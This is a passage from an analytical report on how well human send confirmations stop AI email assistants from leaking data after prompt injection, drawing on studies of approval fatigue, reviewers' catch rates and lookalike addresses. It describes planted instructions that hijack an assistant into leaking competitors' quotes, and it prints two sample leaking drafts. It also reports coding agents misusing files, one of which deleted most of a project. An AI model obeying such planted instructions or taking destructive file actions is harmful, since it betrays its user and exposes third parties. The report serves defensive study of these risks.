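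| Li and colleagues, email task only | Every task | Reporting something odd afterwards | 9.3% with the notice, 15% with the alert |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | Refusing the action | 59.6% |
| Yan, model screening first | 7 of 10 prompts | Refusing the action | 53.9% |
| Yan, own standing rules | 7 of 18 actions | Refusing, or a "never" rule | 39.6% |

The refusal rates of 13.6% and 59.6% measure different quantities, so averaging them or picking whichever suits an argument would be misleading. Most of the difference between them has little to do with how careful the participants were.

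People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses several experiments, including one in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though the researchers had told them how common cancerous images were.

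The same thing happens with email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had people work through 300 emails in a simulated clerical job that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. As automatic defences remove more attacks, people get worse at catching the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call the prevalence paradox. A model that almost never obeys a planted instruction will produce very few bad drafts, so its user will be poor at spotting them.

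Rarity would explain part of the gap between Anthropic's testers, who encountered one dangerous command, and Yan's participants, for whom more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, but it can't explain all of it. In Yan's screened group, seven prompts in ten were for unrequested actions, yet people caught no more of them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that participants still approved 55% of unsafe requests through a conventional prompt when half of all requests were malicious. Every task in Li and colleagues' experiment contained an attack, but people who miss the first one have no reason to expect another.

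Whether people refuse a harmful action depends largely on whether they can see the problem on the screen. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so participants only had to remember what the user had asked for. Anyone who reads commands could clearly see that Anthropic's were dangerous. In Li and colleagues' email task, the leak appeared on the screen only if someone went looking for it.

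People also can't tell from their own confidence when they have missed something. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing coding agents. Their rate of detecting defects varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who were initially confident that they could spot problems noticed 8.0% of the attacks, and the less confident noticed 8.9%. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, including the one that let most of the unrequested actions through.

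Technical expertise doesn't clearly help. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people with an advanced technical background noticed slightly less than the others under every kind of warning (6.8% against 9.6% with the one-time notice). The researchers call this the expert's paradox, and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust how it works. If the percentages count tasks, the gap is between 14 of 207 and 33 of 342, which could easily be chance. But in *Phishing for the Truth*, an experiment in which 117 people managed 50 emails, those with formal training in information systems also did worse overall.

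Anthropic's professional testers caught far less than Yan's non-developers did. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to conclude that knowledge makes people worse reviewers, but the results do undermine the hope that a company can fix the problem by having its technical staff do the approving.

Participants' expectations also make a difference. In *Phishing for the Truth*, the researchers told only half of the participants that the study was about phishing. That half handled the phishing emails significantly better. They took longer to decide and were better at telling phishing from real email, rather than just more suspicious of everything. Anthropic's testers had no such hint. All of Li and colleagues' participants got some kind of warning, but only 24% of those with the one-time notice noticed it. Yan's participants had a strong hint. Five of the eight questions they answered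 beforehand described an assistant doing something the user hadn't asked for, including posting a public update and reading private messages, both of which the assistant tried to do minutes later.

Like Anthropic's testers, the purchasing manager rarely sees a bad draft, and nobody has warned her about this one. But the message is in ordinary language and she knows what she asked for, which makes her more like Yan's participants. Unlike either group, she has something of her own to lose. Her chance of refusing might lie between 14% and 60%, but it could be below 14% if the attacker has hidden the leak well. No experiment has narrowed this range, because none has given people realistic drafts of their own email with a rare leak among them.

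### From a catch rate to a leak risk

A catch rate alone doesn't tell anyone how much safer a confirmation makes an assistant, because the user can only refuse a message that the software shows to her. Three quantities matter. Let *h* be the chance that an attack hijacks the assistant, *d* the chance that a dialog then appears, and *a* the chance that the user approves the bad message when it does. The message goes out either because no dialog appeared or because the user approved it:

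leak risk = *h* × ((1 − *d*) + *d* × *a*)

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack succeeds against the model 1% of the time and that a dialog appears in 90% of those cases. Suppose also that users approve dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, who approved 86.4% of them.

In 10% of hijacks, no dialog appears and the message leaks. In the other 90%, the user approves the message with a probability of 86.4%, so another 77.8% of all hijacks (0.90 × 0.864) end in a leak, for a total of 87.8%. Since the chance of a hijack is 1%, the confirmation reduces the risk of a leak from 1% to about 0.88%.

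Yan's participants approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions when they decided each one. With that rate, the same sum gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.403 = 0.463, and a leak risk of about 0.46%. The same dialog on the same assistant therefore prevents either an eighth of the leaks or more than half of them, depending on which experiment better describes its users. Across 10,000 such attacks, a company would see 88 leaks in the first case and 46 in the second. It would see 96 if its users behaved like Anthropic's testers late in a session, who approved about 95%.

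The share of leaks that the dialog prevents is *d* multiplied by the catch rate, so a good reviewer can't make up for a dialog that often fails to appear. If it appeared in only half of the hijacks, reviewers as good as Yan's would prevent about 30% of the leaks instead of 54%. In the original example, a 0.10% risk would remain even if the user never approved a bad message, all of it from cases in which no dialog appeared. The risk would also be 0.10% if the user approved everything but the model were hijacked a tenth as often.

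The formula probably overstates how well confirmations work, because people will naturally fill it in with averages from ordinary use. Where the model decides when to ask, *d* would probably be lower during an attack than in ordinary use. The attacks that get past a good model are also likely to read like normal correspondence, which would raise *a*. A test that shows people only obvious attacks won't detect this.

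Users sometimes refuse harmless actions too. Suppose a user reviews 1,000 messages, ten of which are leaks, and refuses harmful and harmless messages at the same rates as Yan's participants. She stops six of the ten leaks but also refuses about 58 of the 990 messages she wanted to send, so roughly nine in ten of her refusals delay legitimate work.

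## Why do people stop reading approval requests?

When nearly every email a user stops turns out to be harmless, she has good reason to stop fewer. Each time she stops a harmless one, she has to look at it again, decide it was fine and send it anyway. When she clicks Send without reading, there is almost never any harm. The result is approval fatigue, a decline in attention as people answer many similar requests.

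People stop reading approval requests partly because of habituation, which *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) defines as a decreased response to repeated stimulation. They unintentionally stop noticing a dialog they have seen many times, much as they stop hearing a fan. They also learn from experience that skipping the text saves time and rarely causes problems.

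As an invented example, suppose the purchasing manager's assistant drafts thirty emails a day, and one draft in 10,000 contains a leak. A leak would come up about once every sixteen months. If she spent eight seconds on each draft, roughly what Yan's participants spent on each decision, she would do about 22 hours of checking per leak, and she might still miss it. Her company might well think that time worthwhile to keep its suppliers' quotes private, but she has to do the checking, and on nearly every day she would find nothing.

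She may not learn from a failure either, since an attacker who receives the quotes has no reason to tell her. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among users whose awareness was clear from the reports, 83% noticed the harm immediately, but 8% never noticed it, typically because an attacker had silently taken passwords or keys.

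### How quickly attention falls

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains with functional MRI while showing them security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure and fell further with later ones. Experiments like this are small. *From Warning to Wallpaper* describes the same kinds of test, with 25 people in the scanner and 80 in a test that tracked mouse movements on their own computers.

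Users' attention declined less when the warning's appearance kept changing. A new colour or layout doesn't make a warning more likely to be right, so part of the decline must come from repetition itself rather than from users deciding that warnings are pointless.

A weaker response in the visual system doesn't show that people make worse decisions, and results from a scanner may not hold in an office. Later work by the same group partly addressed both limitations. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in a five-day brain-imaging experiment, reported in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*. In the 2018 paper, Vance and colleagues added a three-week field experiment with permission warnings. Users heeded the warnings substantially less often over time, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings changed appearance.

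Android used to list what an app could access on the last page before installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it was there. Three of those who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped. Felt and colleagues suggest that warning fatigue may be a reason, since about 90% of apps displayed such a warning. One woman used to worry about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

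Fatigue can also carry over from one dialog to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the button text made clear that they had a choice. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of software licence agreements had probably trained people to accept, and that the more a dialog resembled one, the more blindly they accepted it. In line with this explanation, two of Felt and colleagues' participants took the permission page for legal terms and had never read it. The manager could therefore be tired of a send dialog the first time she sees it, if it looks like the other dialogs she dismisses.

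### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These approval rates don't prove that nobody reads the requests.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users refuse the right requests. If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who clicked Allow without reading would approve 100%. Claude Code's users refuse more requests than the perfect reviewer in this example, but not necessarily the bad ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the model made fewer bad requests, or that the mix of people who still see requests changed.

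Plans make a more informative comparison. Claude Code can propose a plan before starting a task and wait for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for permission requests in the same product, so they don't accept whatever appears on the screen.

More plans than permission requests deserve to be rejected, so this gap doesn't measure inattention either. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one, since a plan covers a whole task and is partly a matter of taste. A permission request covers one step, usually a harmless one, and refusing it only delays the work. Refusals among Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% as their sessions went on, which is more direct evidence of inattention.

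Some users of these tools notice the same change in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept being similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that reading each request was exhausting. Another said he wouldn't read anything with three hours to deliver something.

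These answers are self-reported by volunteers whom the researchers recruited partly through their contacts and online forums, and people probably read less carefully than they say. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This extra attention to requests that stand out helps more with honest mistakes than with attacks.

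Some systems use a person's past approvals to predict what she would allow in future. Salerno and colleagues conclude that if she clicked Allow because she was tired or running late, such a system will treat the click as her preference and act on it.

### Switching the prompts off

Many users go further than skimming and turn approval requests off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text commands that can do almost anything on a computer.

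Others write standing rules that have the same effect. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users had a rule that broad.

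People who have turned the requests off no longer answer any, so the 97% approval rate covers only the requests that are still shown.

A small survey suggests why people stop reading approval requests. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested ConLeash, a permission tool for AI agents, with 16 participants. Before the test, they asked the participants how they usually handled prompts. Only three said they read them carefully, while 13 said they use "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The 13 may include people who do this only occasionally, because the possible answers were "never", "sometimes", "often" and "always", and the paper doesn't report how many people chose each. When the same people later used an ordinary dialog in the experiment, they picked "Always Allow" in 13.3% of their decisions, but a single click can remove every later prompt for that tool.

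In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks to email a financial report as an attachment. A user who chooses "Always Allow" in a typical dialog approves that message and every later email the tool sends, to any recipient and with any attachment. The researchers described four situations in which an earlier "Always Allow" had let an agent do something the user never intended. In each case, most participants said they hadn't expected that outcome.

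Fatigue raises the leak risk in two ways in the formula from the previous section. Skimming raises *a*, the chance that the user approves a bad message, and switching prompts off lowers *d*, the chance that she sees a dialog at all. In the earlier example with Yan's participants, a dialog appeared in 90% of hijacks and the leak risk was 0.46%. If a quarter of email sessions ran with prompts off, as in Claude Code, *d* would fall to 67.5% and the risk would rise to about 0.60%, even if everyone who still saw a dialog read it as well as before.

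Zhong and colleagues concluded that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases in their collection of reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action; some cases involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code is in that file. In another case, a user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

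Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. This is plausible, and the practitioners' accounts support it, but the counts don't establish it because they show only how often each problem turned up, not how often one caused the other. People also post about disasters far more than about uneventful use, so these reports can't be used to estimate how risky it is to switch prompts off.

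### Warnings that people heed

People do heed some security messages. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used anonymised data from Chrome and Firefox to study how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings in ordinary use. Users continued past warnings about malicious software or phishing sites only 9% to 23% of the time.

Firefox users clicked through 33.0% of warnings about a site's certificate, which a browser uses to check that the site is genuine, while Chrome users clicked through 70.2%. Akhawe and Felt think several differences between the browsers contributed. One is that Firefox could save a user's decision about a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit, so Chrome users may have seen more warnings and paid less attention to each.

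Chrome also named the specific fault, and users dismissed the most common one most often and fastest:

| Fault in the certificate | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | Users who clicked through | About half of the click-throughs came within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

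Akhawe and Felt regard this as consistent with warning fatigue. It isn't proof, because the faults differ in more than frequency. For example, an expired certificate may surprise someone who visits the site every day, while a site whose certificate has an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit.

The phishing and malware warnings were almost never false alarms, so seeing one was strong evidence of danger. Certificate warnings often came from harmless configuration errors, and people took them less seriously. A send confirmation that appears before every email is no evidence of danger at all. The manager sees the same box for a leak as for a lunch invitation, so any sign of trouble has to come from the draft.

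The browser research also gives a reason to be careful with laboratory results. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier experiment in which 46% of participants said they clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. For the same reasons, the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers may not reflect how people behave outside a test.

### How much of this applies to email?

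No published field data appear to show how often people approve, edit or refuse the emails their assistants draft, or how long they look at them first. The usage figures come from coding, and the older experiments from browsers, phones and consent forms. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed are also an imperfect guide to how people use email assistants, since 58.9% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

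Email confirmations may cause less fatigue than coding prompts. Anthropic describes coding prompts as requiring dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and few people send hundreds of emails a day. An email draft is also in ordinary language and goes out under the user's name, so she may read it to check the tone or add a detail. In this respect, a draft is more like a plan, which people do reject, than a shell command.

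But these advantages could shrink with use. Someone who sends ten emails a day sees her fiftieth dialog within a week, and the experiments over five days and three weeks suggest that a night's sleep is unlikely to undo the effect. Some settings add many more prompts. Under ChatGPT's "Always ask", one reply might involve separate prompts to search the mailbox, open a thread and send the message. By the time the last one appears, the manager has clicked Allow twice for steps that hardly mattered. Better drafts will also gradually take away a user's everyday reason for reading, because she will no longer need to correct the tone or the date.

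How much text the dialog shows at first will matter too. Users clicked the "Help me understand" button on Chrome's certificate warning 1.6% of the time. People are surely more curious about their own email than about certificates, but anyone who approves ChatGPT's prompt without clicking "Details" hasn't seen the message being sent.

The companies that make these assistants could answer part of this question from their own logs, as Akhawe and Felt did with browser data. A 120-word email takes about half a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so a user who clicks Send two seconds after the draft appears can't have read it all. A slow click is weaker evidence that she did read it, since she may have been on the phone.

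## Do people notice private information in a draft they are reviewing?

A user who reads every word of a draft still has to recognise that something in it shouldn't be there. People miss private information even when they can see the whole text and it has fewer than 80 words.

### When the leaking draft is the better-written one

In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave each of 300 people in the United States one of six writing tasks, such as updating colleagues on Slack or answering their mother's question about work. Participants read invented background material, such as notes or calendar entries, and wrote the message themselves. They then saw an AI agent's message for the same task and chose which of the two they would rather use, or answered that both looked good. The agent's message always contained private details, but the researchers didn't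 mention privacy until after participants had chosen.

The researchers scored harm by each participant's own standards. After participants made their choice, the researchers listed the private items in the agent's message and explained what type of information each was, who would receive it and whose privacy was at stake. Participants rated each item on a seven-point scale, and ratings of "somewhat harmful" or above counted as harmful. A participant's disclosure rate is the share of the items they rated harmful that appear in a message. If a participant rated two trip details harmful and their own post included one, their rate was 50%. Anyone who rated nothing harmful scored zero.

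| Task | Private details in the agent's message | Average disclosure rate in people's own messages | Participants who rated each item harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update colleagues on Slack | The user's money troubles | 42% | 50% to 66% |
| Post about a trip on Facebook | Flight, hotel and name on the booking | 23.3% | 74% to 88% |
| Help a friend who is applying for a job | Illness in a rival candidate's family | 3% | 66% to 80% |
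| Post on Facebook as a therapist | A named patient's recovery | 21% | 32% to 50% |
| Answer a mother's question about work | The employer's confidential plans | 3% | 54% to 64% |
| Post book news as an editor | An unannounced release date and marketing plan | 2% | 20% to 54% |

People writing their own messages almost never revealed their employer's plans. The rival timber quotes are a similar kind of secret, so the purchasing manager probably wouldn't have typed them into her reply. This leaves open whether she would object when the assistant includes them.

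Across all six tasks, the average disclosure rate was 15.7% in the messages people wrote. In the messages they chose, the reported rate was 38.4% counting only clear preferences for the agent's message, and 55.0% when "both look good" was also counted. The wider count makes sense for a send dialog, because a user who doesn't object to the agent's draft will presumably send it. By that count, 48.0% of participants accepted the agent's message.

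The two higher disclosure rates don't fit the rest of the paper. Zhang and colleagues sorted participants into six groups by behaviour. By their description, 80 people rated nothing harmful, and another 71 kept their own message and disclosed nothing harmful in it. So at most 149 of the 300 could have disclosed anything they considered harmful, and the average rate can't be above 49.7%. Most likely, the totals include 58 people who accepted the agent's message but saw no harm in any of it. Without them, the rate is roughly 30% to 35%, still about double the rate in people's own writing.

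In the groups that saw harm once the researchers pointed it out, 85 of the 216 people (39%) had rejected the agent's message and given privacy as a reason, which is closer to a catch rate. Another 38 had rejected it without mentioning privacy, mostly because it didn't sound like them. One admitted that their own message was less polished, but "it still had my voice". These 38 people stopped a leak by accident, and might have accepted the message if the assistant had imitated their style better.

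Another 64 people accepted a message that they later judged harmful. Of these, 56.2% praised the message's detail, which they found useful and took as a sign of accuracy. In several of these messages, much of the detail was private information, so the leak may have made the draft more appealing. The remaining 29 had disclosed the same harmful items in their own messages.

Almost two-thirds of participants (63.7%) said they would rather review the agent's message than let it go out automatically. But when they explained their worries about delegating such tasks, only 15.3% mentioned privacy before the researchers raised it, compared with 36.7% afterwards. They mostly worried about mistakes and about sounding unlike themselves, and users with those worries will check a draft for mistakes and tone.

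Participants chose between two messages rather than approving one in a send dialog. They had just written their own version, so they could compare the agent's with it, and Zhang and colleagues think this may have made them more alert than ordinary users. On the other hand, the secrets were invented, and participants couldn't edit the agent's message, although many real users could. None of the six tasks was an email, and no attacker was involved.

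The agent's messages also came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers picked cases in which the model had leaked everything it could. *Privacy in Action* (2025) reports that GPT-4o leaked 33.06% of the time on the full set of test cases the researchers drew from, or 8.32% with a privacy-checking step.

### Secrets that people had just typed in

People may guard invented secrets less carefully than real ones. The same research group addressed this in a follow-up, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 450 participants first entered true things that they didn't want colleagues or relatives to know, such as a doctor's appointment or a debt. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family holiday.

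For 150 participants, the agent could use everything they had entered, and it revealed at least one secret from each of them. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the agent's messages had contained any sensitive information, 94 of the 150 (63%) said yes. The other 37% had overlooked or forgotten something they had marked as private during a study that took about 15 minutes.

Fifty people had to approve or edit every message before it went out, which makes them the group most like users of a send confirmation. Of these, 31 noticed sensitive information, and 30 of those removed at least one private item. Most of the failures came from the 19 who didn't notice any.

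Having to approve each message seems to have barely helped people notice private information. In a second group of 50, participants could only watch as the agent posted, and 29 of them noticed. In a third, the agent stopped for approval only when a detector flagged a message, and 34 noticed. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage of asking only when there is a risk, but a difference of three people out of 50 could easily be due to chance.

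The figure of 30 out of 50 is probably too high as a catch rate for email. The secrets were the participants' own and fresh in their minds, and the software gave every group the same reminders about sensitive content. Participants also had several chances to catch a disclosure, because the agent's five messages contained more than two on average. Someone who removed one and let another through still counts among the 30. The manager has less help noticing a leak, since the quotes arrived weeks ago and belong to other firms.

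### Clinicians who review AI drafts at work

Some doctors and nurses already review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which they can send, edit or replace with their own. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzes the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that trials elsewhere also found low uptake, and that clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

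These reviewers clearly don't approve every draft as written. That doesn't show they would notice a leak, because they may rarely see one. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test by Tse and colleagues, in which GPT-4 answered messages sent from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Parents and others can also write from these accounts, so a reply may reveal something a teenager told the doctor in confidence. GPT-4 disclosed confidential information without being asked in fewer than 1% of cases, so a clinician could correct the tone and medical advice in a hundred such drafts and never see a leak.

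Careful review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had many to find. Checking notes also takes time. In a separate simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI draft, whereas Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision.

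Professionals do much worse when a wrong answer looks authoritative. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

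Reading a mammogram is harder than reading an email, and these errors had nothing to do with privacy. But a send dialog also presents a finished answer, usually after a run of good ones, and the user has to think of a reason to reject it. Experience helped the radiologists, and a manager who has handled supplier contracts for years might likewise be quicker to see that a price doesn't belong in a reply.

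### Two drafts to the timber supplier

How hard this is depends on how the leak is written. Suppose the supplier had also asked, in his last email, whether the furniture company would order again in the summer. The manager still wants only to confirm the delivery date. Her assistant could leak the competitors' prices in either of these drafts:

> Thursday 12 March works for us. Please deliver to the rear entrance before noon.
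>
> QUOTES ON FILE: Harlow Timber, oak, £1,340 per m³. Brandt & Sons, oak, £1,310 per m³. Both valid to 30 April.

> Thursday 12 March works for us. Please deliver to the rear entrance before noon. We'd be glad to order from you again in the summer, though your oak is about 6% more expensive than our best current quote.

The block of price quotes in the first draft looks out of place. It has its own heading, names two other firms and is unrelated to the sentences above it. The manager could catch it without reading it closely, because a reply about a delivery date shouldn't contain a price list.

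The leak in the second draft is half a sentence long. It is true, it answers a question the supplier asked, and it has the same friendly tone as the rest. But it gives away nearly as much, because the supplier can divide his own price of £1,390 by 1.06 to get about £1,311, which is within a pound or so of Brandt's price.

The manager might write that sentence herself on another day to get a discount, so she can't tell from the wording alone whether it is a leak or a negotiating tactic. She has to ask herself whether she meant to raise the subject.

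Models can produce leaks of this second kind without an attacker. *Say Something Else* (2026) describes a user who wants a day off for a job interview and asks an agent to write to the boss. A careless agent explains that the time is for a second-round interview. The reason is accurate and relevant, but it is what the user wanted to hide. The message to the mother in the 2024 experiment was similar, because she had asked about work and the agent told her about it.

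Leaks that convey a private fact without quoting it may be the more common kind. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested systems in which several AI agents work together. Of the leaks it detected, 8% repeated a planted marker word for word, and 10% contained data in a standard format, such as a card number. The other 82% conveyed the private fact by its meaning, for example by stating that a balance was over $50,000 instead of giving the figure. Many of the leaks passed between agents and not to outsiders, so the proportions in email could be different.

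Attackers can choose which kind of leak to ask for. A planted instruction to "include the other quotes" might produce the first draft, while one to "mention how our price compares" would produce something like the second.

### Skimming, proofreading and length

No experiment seems to compare two such drafts directly, but research on proofreading suggests that the problem in the second would be harder to catch. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people find spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning, which they can detect only by relating several words or sentences to each other. Noise in the room makes people worse at finding errors of meaning, but not misspellings. To see what is wrong with the second draft, which contains neither kind of error, the manager has to compare it with an instruction that isn't on the page.

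What people look for also affects how much they take in. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) tracked the eyes of 60 Swedish speakers as they read pages of 146 words, about the length of a fairly full email. Compared with normal reading, participants skipped more words and finished sooner when they skimmed, and took longer when they checked the spelling. They understood less in both cases. A user who polishes a draft may therefore know less about its content than one who simply reads it.

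Skimmers in this experiment spread their time evenly over the page instead of reading the opening and ignoring the rest. But Strukelj and Niehorster had told them to skim a whole text. The manager only wants to check that the date is right, and in both drafts above the date is in the first sentence. She can stop reading there, so she could miss private information near the end.

Length matters most when people spend a fixed time on each message. Someone who reads a 120-word email in half a minute can read 32 words in eight seconds. That covers all of a two-line note, a little over a quarter of a 120-word email and about a tenth of a 300-word one. If the leak is equally likely to be anywhere in the message, those fractions are also the user's chance of reading it. Skimming would let users cover more of the text, but they would understand less of it. People may spend more time on longer emails,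 but reading all 300 words at the same pace would take 75 seconds.

The closest direct test of length is *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people judged an AI model's answers to 15 logic questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven of them had a wrong conclusion. Participants rejected an estimated 54% of the wrong answers when these were of medium length, compared with 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long.

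These results don't establish that medium-length emails are safest. The margins of error are wide, running from 13% to 42% for short answers and from 36% to 71% for medium ones. Each question also had only one answer, of one length, and the seven wrong answers were split among three length groups. Each percentage therefore depends on two or three questions on average, and the medium-length wrong answers may have contained more obvious errors. The errors were also all faults of logic in the conclusion, whereas a leak can appear anywhere and involve no faulty logic.

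Friedman and colleagues suggest repeating the test with answers of 50, 100 and 150 words that all contain the same information. Researchers could test send confirmations similarly by putting the same sentence that leaks private information into drafts of different lengths and counting how many people send each draft.

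## Can people tell a wrong recipient from the right one?

The purchasing manager could miss the paragraph of competitors' prices and still stop the attack by noticing the wrong address in the copy field. But people often fail to spot lookalike addresses, and many recipient fields don't show the address. She could therefore miss the wrong address too, even though it looks easier to check because it is short and she has a correct one to compare it with.

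### What a recipient field shows

Suppose the supplier's accounts department uses accounts@fenwicktimber.example and the attacker uses accounts@fenwlcktimber.example, with an "l" in place of the "i". Some mail programs show the manager the full address, but others show only a display name such as "Fenwick Accounts". Senders choose their own display names, so the attacker can use the same one.

The domain, the part of an address after the @, determines whose server receives the message. The part before the @ identifies a mailbox on that server, and the domain's owner can name mailboxes as they like.

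| What the user sees | Can an outsider choose it? |
|---|---|
| Display name | Yes, including the name of a real contact |
| Part before the @ | Yes, at their own domain |
| Domain | Any that nobody has registered, but not the supplier's own |
| Group or channel name | Yes, for groups they create; the name doesn't show who the members are |
| Copied and blind-copied addresses | Only by getting the assistant to add them |
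| Guest list of an invitation | Yes, for events they create; otherwise only through the assistant |

Other recipients can't see blind-copied addresses, and neither can the user if the confirmation dialog omits that field. A meeting invitation can also leak data through its description, which everyone on the guest list can usually read.

An attacker can sometimes forge the sender's address on an incoming email so that it appears to come from the supplier's real domain. This doesn't help them collect the reply, because a message addressed to that domain goes to the supplier. Unless they have broken into the supplier's mailbox or can read some other place the assistant writes to, they need the outgoing message to go to an address of their own, on a domain that can resemble the supplier's but can't be the same.

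Imitating a real email domain is cheap. Szurdi and Christin (2017) bought 76 misspelled domains for the experiment reported in *Email Typosquatting*, when registering a domain cost about $8 to $20 a year.

### Lookalike domains and familiar names

Most experiments on how well people read addresses concern links and incoming messages, not people's own outgoing mail. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested whether people would fall for phishing links in emails. The control group could check a link only by hovering over it to see its address in a small browser tooltip. Of those who saw each lookalike domain, 91.3% fell for "googie", 88.2% for "mircosoft" and 61.1% for "paypai". The average across all seven lookalikes was 79%.

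Some of these people may never have hovered over the link, so the figures combine people who didn't look with people who looked but didn't notice. When a recipient field shows a display name and reveals the address only on a click, users can likewise fail to click or fail to notice that the address is wrong.

People also misread addresses that are in full view. *What is this URL's Destination?* (Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters, 2020) asked 1,929 people where each of 23 web addresses would lead. Twelve put an organisation's name next to a filler word. For example, profile.facebook.com belongs to Facebook, but facebook.profile.com belongs to whoever owns profile.com, because the owner's name comes immediately before ".com".

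Participants got 5.2 out of 6 right on average when the organisation owned the domain, and 1.2 out of 6 when its name was only a prefix. The first score doesn't show much skill, since always picking the organisation's name would get all six questions of the first kind right and all six of the second kind wrong. About a third of participants did that. Only 8.3% answered all twelve correctly. The heaviest technology users, many of whom had coding experience, recognised 25.4% of the misleading addresses, compared with 15.9% for the least technical group.

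Another address in the survey, facebook.com@google.com, has the form of an email address. It leads to Google, because the part before the @ in a web address is also only a user name. 14.7% of participants answered Google, and 28.3% answered Facebook. People might do better with email, where they have more practice with the @ sign. But an attacker can easily put a supplier's web address before the @, as in fenwicktimber.example@mailbox.example, and a hurried reader may stop at the familiar part.

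The survey probably overestimates how well the general public can tell where an address leads. Albakry and colleagues recruited from paid-survey sites, whose users tend to be more technical than average, and left out most of the tricks that phishers use. They also asked participants directly where each address led, whereas nobody asks the manager that when there is a reply to send. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, found that people were confident they could identify a website from its address but were vulnerable to techniques that disguise it.

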